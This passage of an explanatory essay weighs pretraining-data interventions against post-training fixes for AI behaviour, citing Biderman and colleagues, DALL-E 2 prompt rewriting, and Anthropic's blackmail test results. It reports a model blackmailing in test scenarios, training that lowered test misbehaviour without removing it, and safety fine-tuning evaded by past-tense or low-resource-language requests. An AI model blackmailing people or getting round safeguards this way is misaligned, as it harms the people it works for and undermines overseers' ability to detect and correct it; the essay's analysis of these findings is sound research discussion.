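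AI Futures Project accepts that it could be wrong and says that, if it is, developers should remove stories about misaligned AI from the training data or teach models how to treat such stories. But removing them is a pretraining intervention, so developers would have to test it through the same slow process that makes them prefer post-training.

### The argument against fixing models afterwards

Biderman and colleagues argue that correcting a finished model leaves the cause of the problem in place. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 mostly drew white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This made the images more varied but didn't remove the model's bias. Biderman and colleagues also point out that safety fine-tuning often fails when a user asks for something harmful in the past tense or in a language with little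 training data, and that further fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken it.

They propose three increasingly difficult research goals: to *predict* a property of a model before training ends, to *intervene* when training is heading toward an undesirable result, and eventually to *design* training that reliably produces the properties developers want. Each would be useful even before the next is possible. For instance, a reliable prediction could save a developer from completing a bad run.

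Some engineers say that large experiments and later fixes are enough as long as models keep improving. Biderman and colleagues accept that this has worked, but argue that without a theory, developers can't anticipate failures or know whether a fix will work at the next scale. Some safety researchers say that models will be deployed before anyone understands them more deeply. Biderman and colleagues reply that short-term fixes are often necessary and that research on training should supplement them.

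Biderman and colleagues' examples show that late fixes can be shallow, but not that a developer had a better option at the time. In one case they describe, a developer wants an image model to draw women in each profession as often as official employment statistics report. Matching those proportions in the training data isn't enough, and no known training method reliably produces them in the model's images. Until researchers can predict such effects, a developer who changes the pretraining data to correct a bias is also guessing. This is a good reason to fund the research, but a weaker reason to replace late fixes in the next product.

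### What is measurable and what matters

A more serious criticism is that quick feedback may lead developers to improve test scores instead of values. Anthropic's own results support this concern. Training Claude to behave well in scenarios like its blackmail test reduced misbehaviour on that test but not on a separate set of automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received such training, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. Anthropic considers this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without greatly reducing it.

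But Anthropic found both the problem and better training data by using broader tests. This is a reason to keep some tests very different from the training examples, but not to adopt interventions whose effects nobody can measure.

Developers can also reply that an intervention they can't measure may do harm without their knowing. Several sensible ideas went wrong in research on late training. In one case, training examples of good judgement taught Gemini to question simple arithmetic. The Google DeepMind team found the fault and corrected the data. Correcting the same kind of fault at the source in a pretraining corpus would have required another pretraining run.

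This reply supports caution about untested changes, but it doesn't show that the existing corpus is safe. A developer who leaves the corpus alone is still training on text whose effects on values are mostly unmeasured. The one advantage of the existing mix is that earlier models trained on similar text have been tested and used by the public. That record is less reassuring when a new model works with more autonomy than its predecessors, as Claude 4 did.

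For the next release, developers have good reason to rely mainly on interventions they can test, provided that they also test behaviour far from the training examples. They also have reason to study pretraining, because a company that trains a new base model every year chooses a corpus each time, and a half-million-dollar experiment could inform several of those choices. The main risk is that results from small models won't apply to large ones, which developers can reduce only by running some of the comparisons at more than one model size.
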